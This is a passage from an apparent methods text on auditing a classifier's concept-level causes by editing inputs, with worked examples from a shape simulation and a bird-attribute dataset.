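2. Choose inputs on which the edit could make a difference.
3. Change the concept and hold the other recorded concepts fixed. Ask someone who cannot see the output to label the edited input again, and discard it if another concept has changed. Make some control edits of similar size that change no recorded concept.
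4. If the output changes more often than in the controls, replace the circle with a tail. If it does not, the concept may only share a hidden cause with the output, or it may act through a concept that the edit held fixed.
5. For each edge marked Z ↔ Ŷ, look for the missing concept by comparing inputs that have the same recorded concepts but different outputs. Then edit that concept too.
6. Edit a few concepts that have no edge to the output, in case the search missed a weak effect.

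In the simulation with shapes, the output is 1 only when an image has both a vertical and a horizontal bar. With horizontal bars left off the list of concepts, FCI returned V o→ Ŷ for vertical bars and T ↔ Ŷ for triangles, so the auditor edits vertical bars first, then triangles. The results below assume that the shape detectors make no mistakes.

| Edit | Images chosen | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
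| Erase the vertical bar | 20 with output 1 | 20 |
| Erase the triangle | 20 with a triangle and output 1 | 0 |
| Draw a triangle | 20 with no triangle and output 0 | 0 |
| Erase a patch of background | 20 with output 1 | 0 |

The first row shows that V, previously only a possible cause, is a definite one. No amount of observational data on these concepts could have shown this. The next two rows are consistent with the two-headed arrow, but they do not rule out a small effect. An edit that changed 14 per cent of outputs would still leave all 20 of a row's outputs unchanged about one time in 20.

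The auditor then looks for the missing concept. Among images with both a vertical bar and a triangle, every image with output 1 has a horizontal bar and none with output 0 does. Erasing the horizontal bar from 20 images with output 1 changes all 20 outputs, which confirms that the horizontal bar is another cause.

The result can depend on which images the auditor edits. Only 10 per cent of images without a vertical bar have a horizontal one, so drawing a vertical bar would rarely change the output. An auditor who tried this on 20 random images without a vertical bar would have a 12 per cent chance of seeing no change, and might wrongly conclude that the vertical bar is not a cause.

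Some causes are visible only when the auditor changes two concepts together. If a network outputs "gull" whenever a photograph contains either sea or white wings, removing only one of them from a photograph that has both does not change the output. The bird data have 26 attributes, which form 325 pairs. If a search left five possible causes, the auditor could start with the ten pairs among those.

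Edits on hand-picked images show that an effect exists, but not how large it is on average. All 20 outputs changed when the auditor erased the vertical bar, because those images had been chosen for having output 1. To estimate the average direct effect of 42 points, the auditor would need to compare the model's outputs with and without the bar on a random sample of all images.
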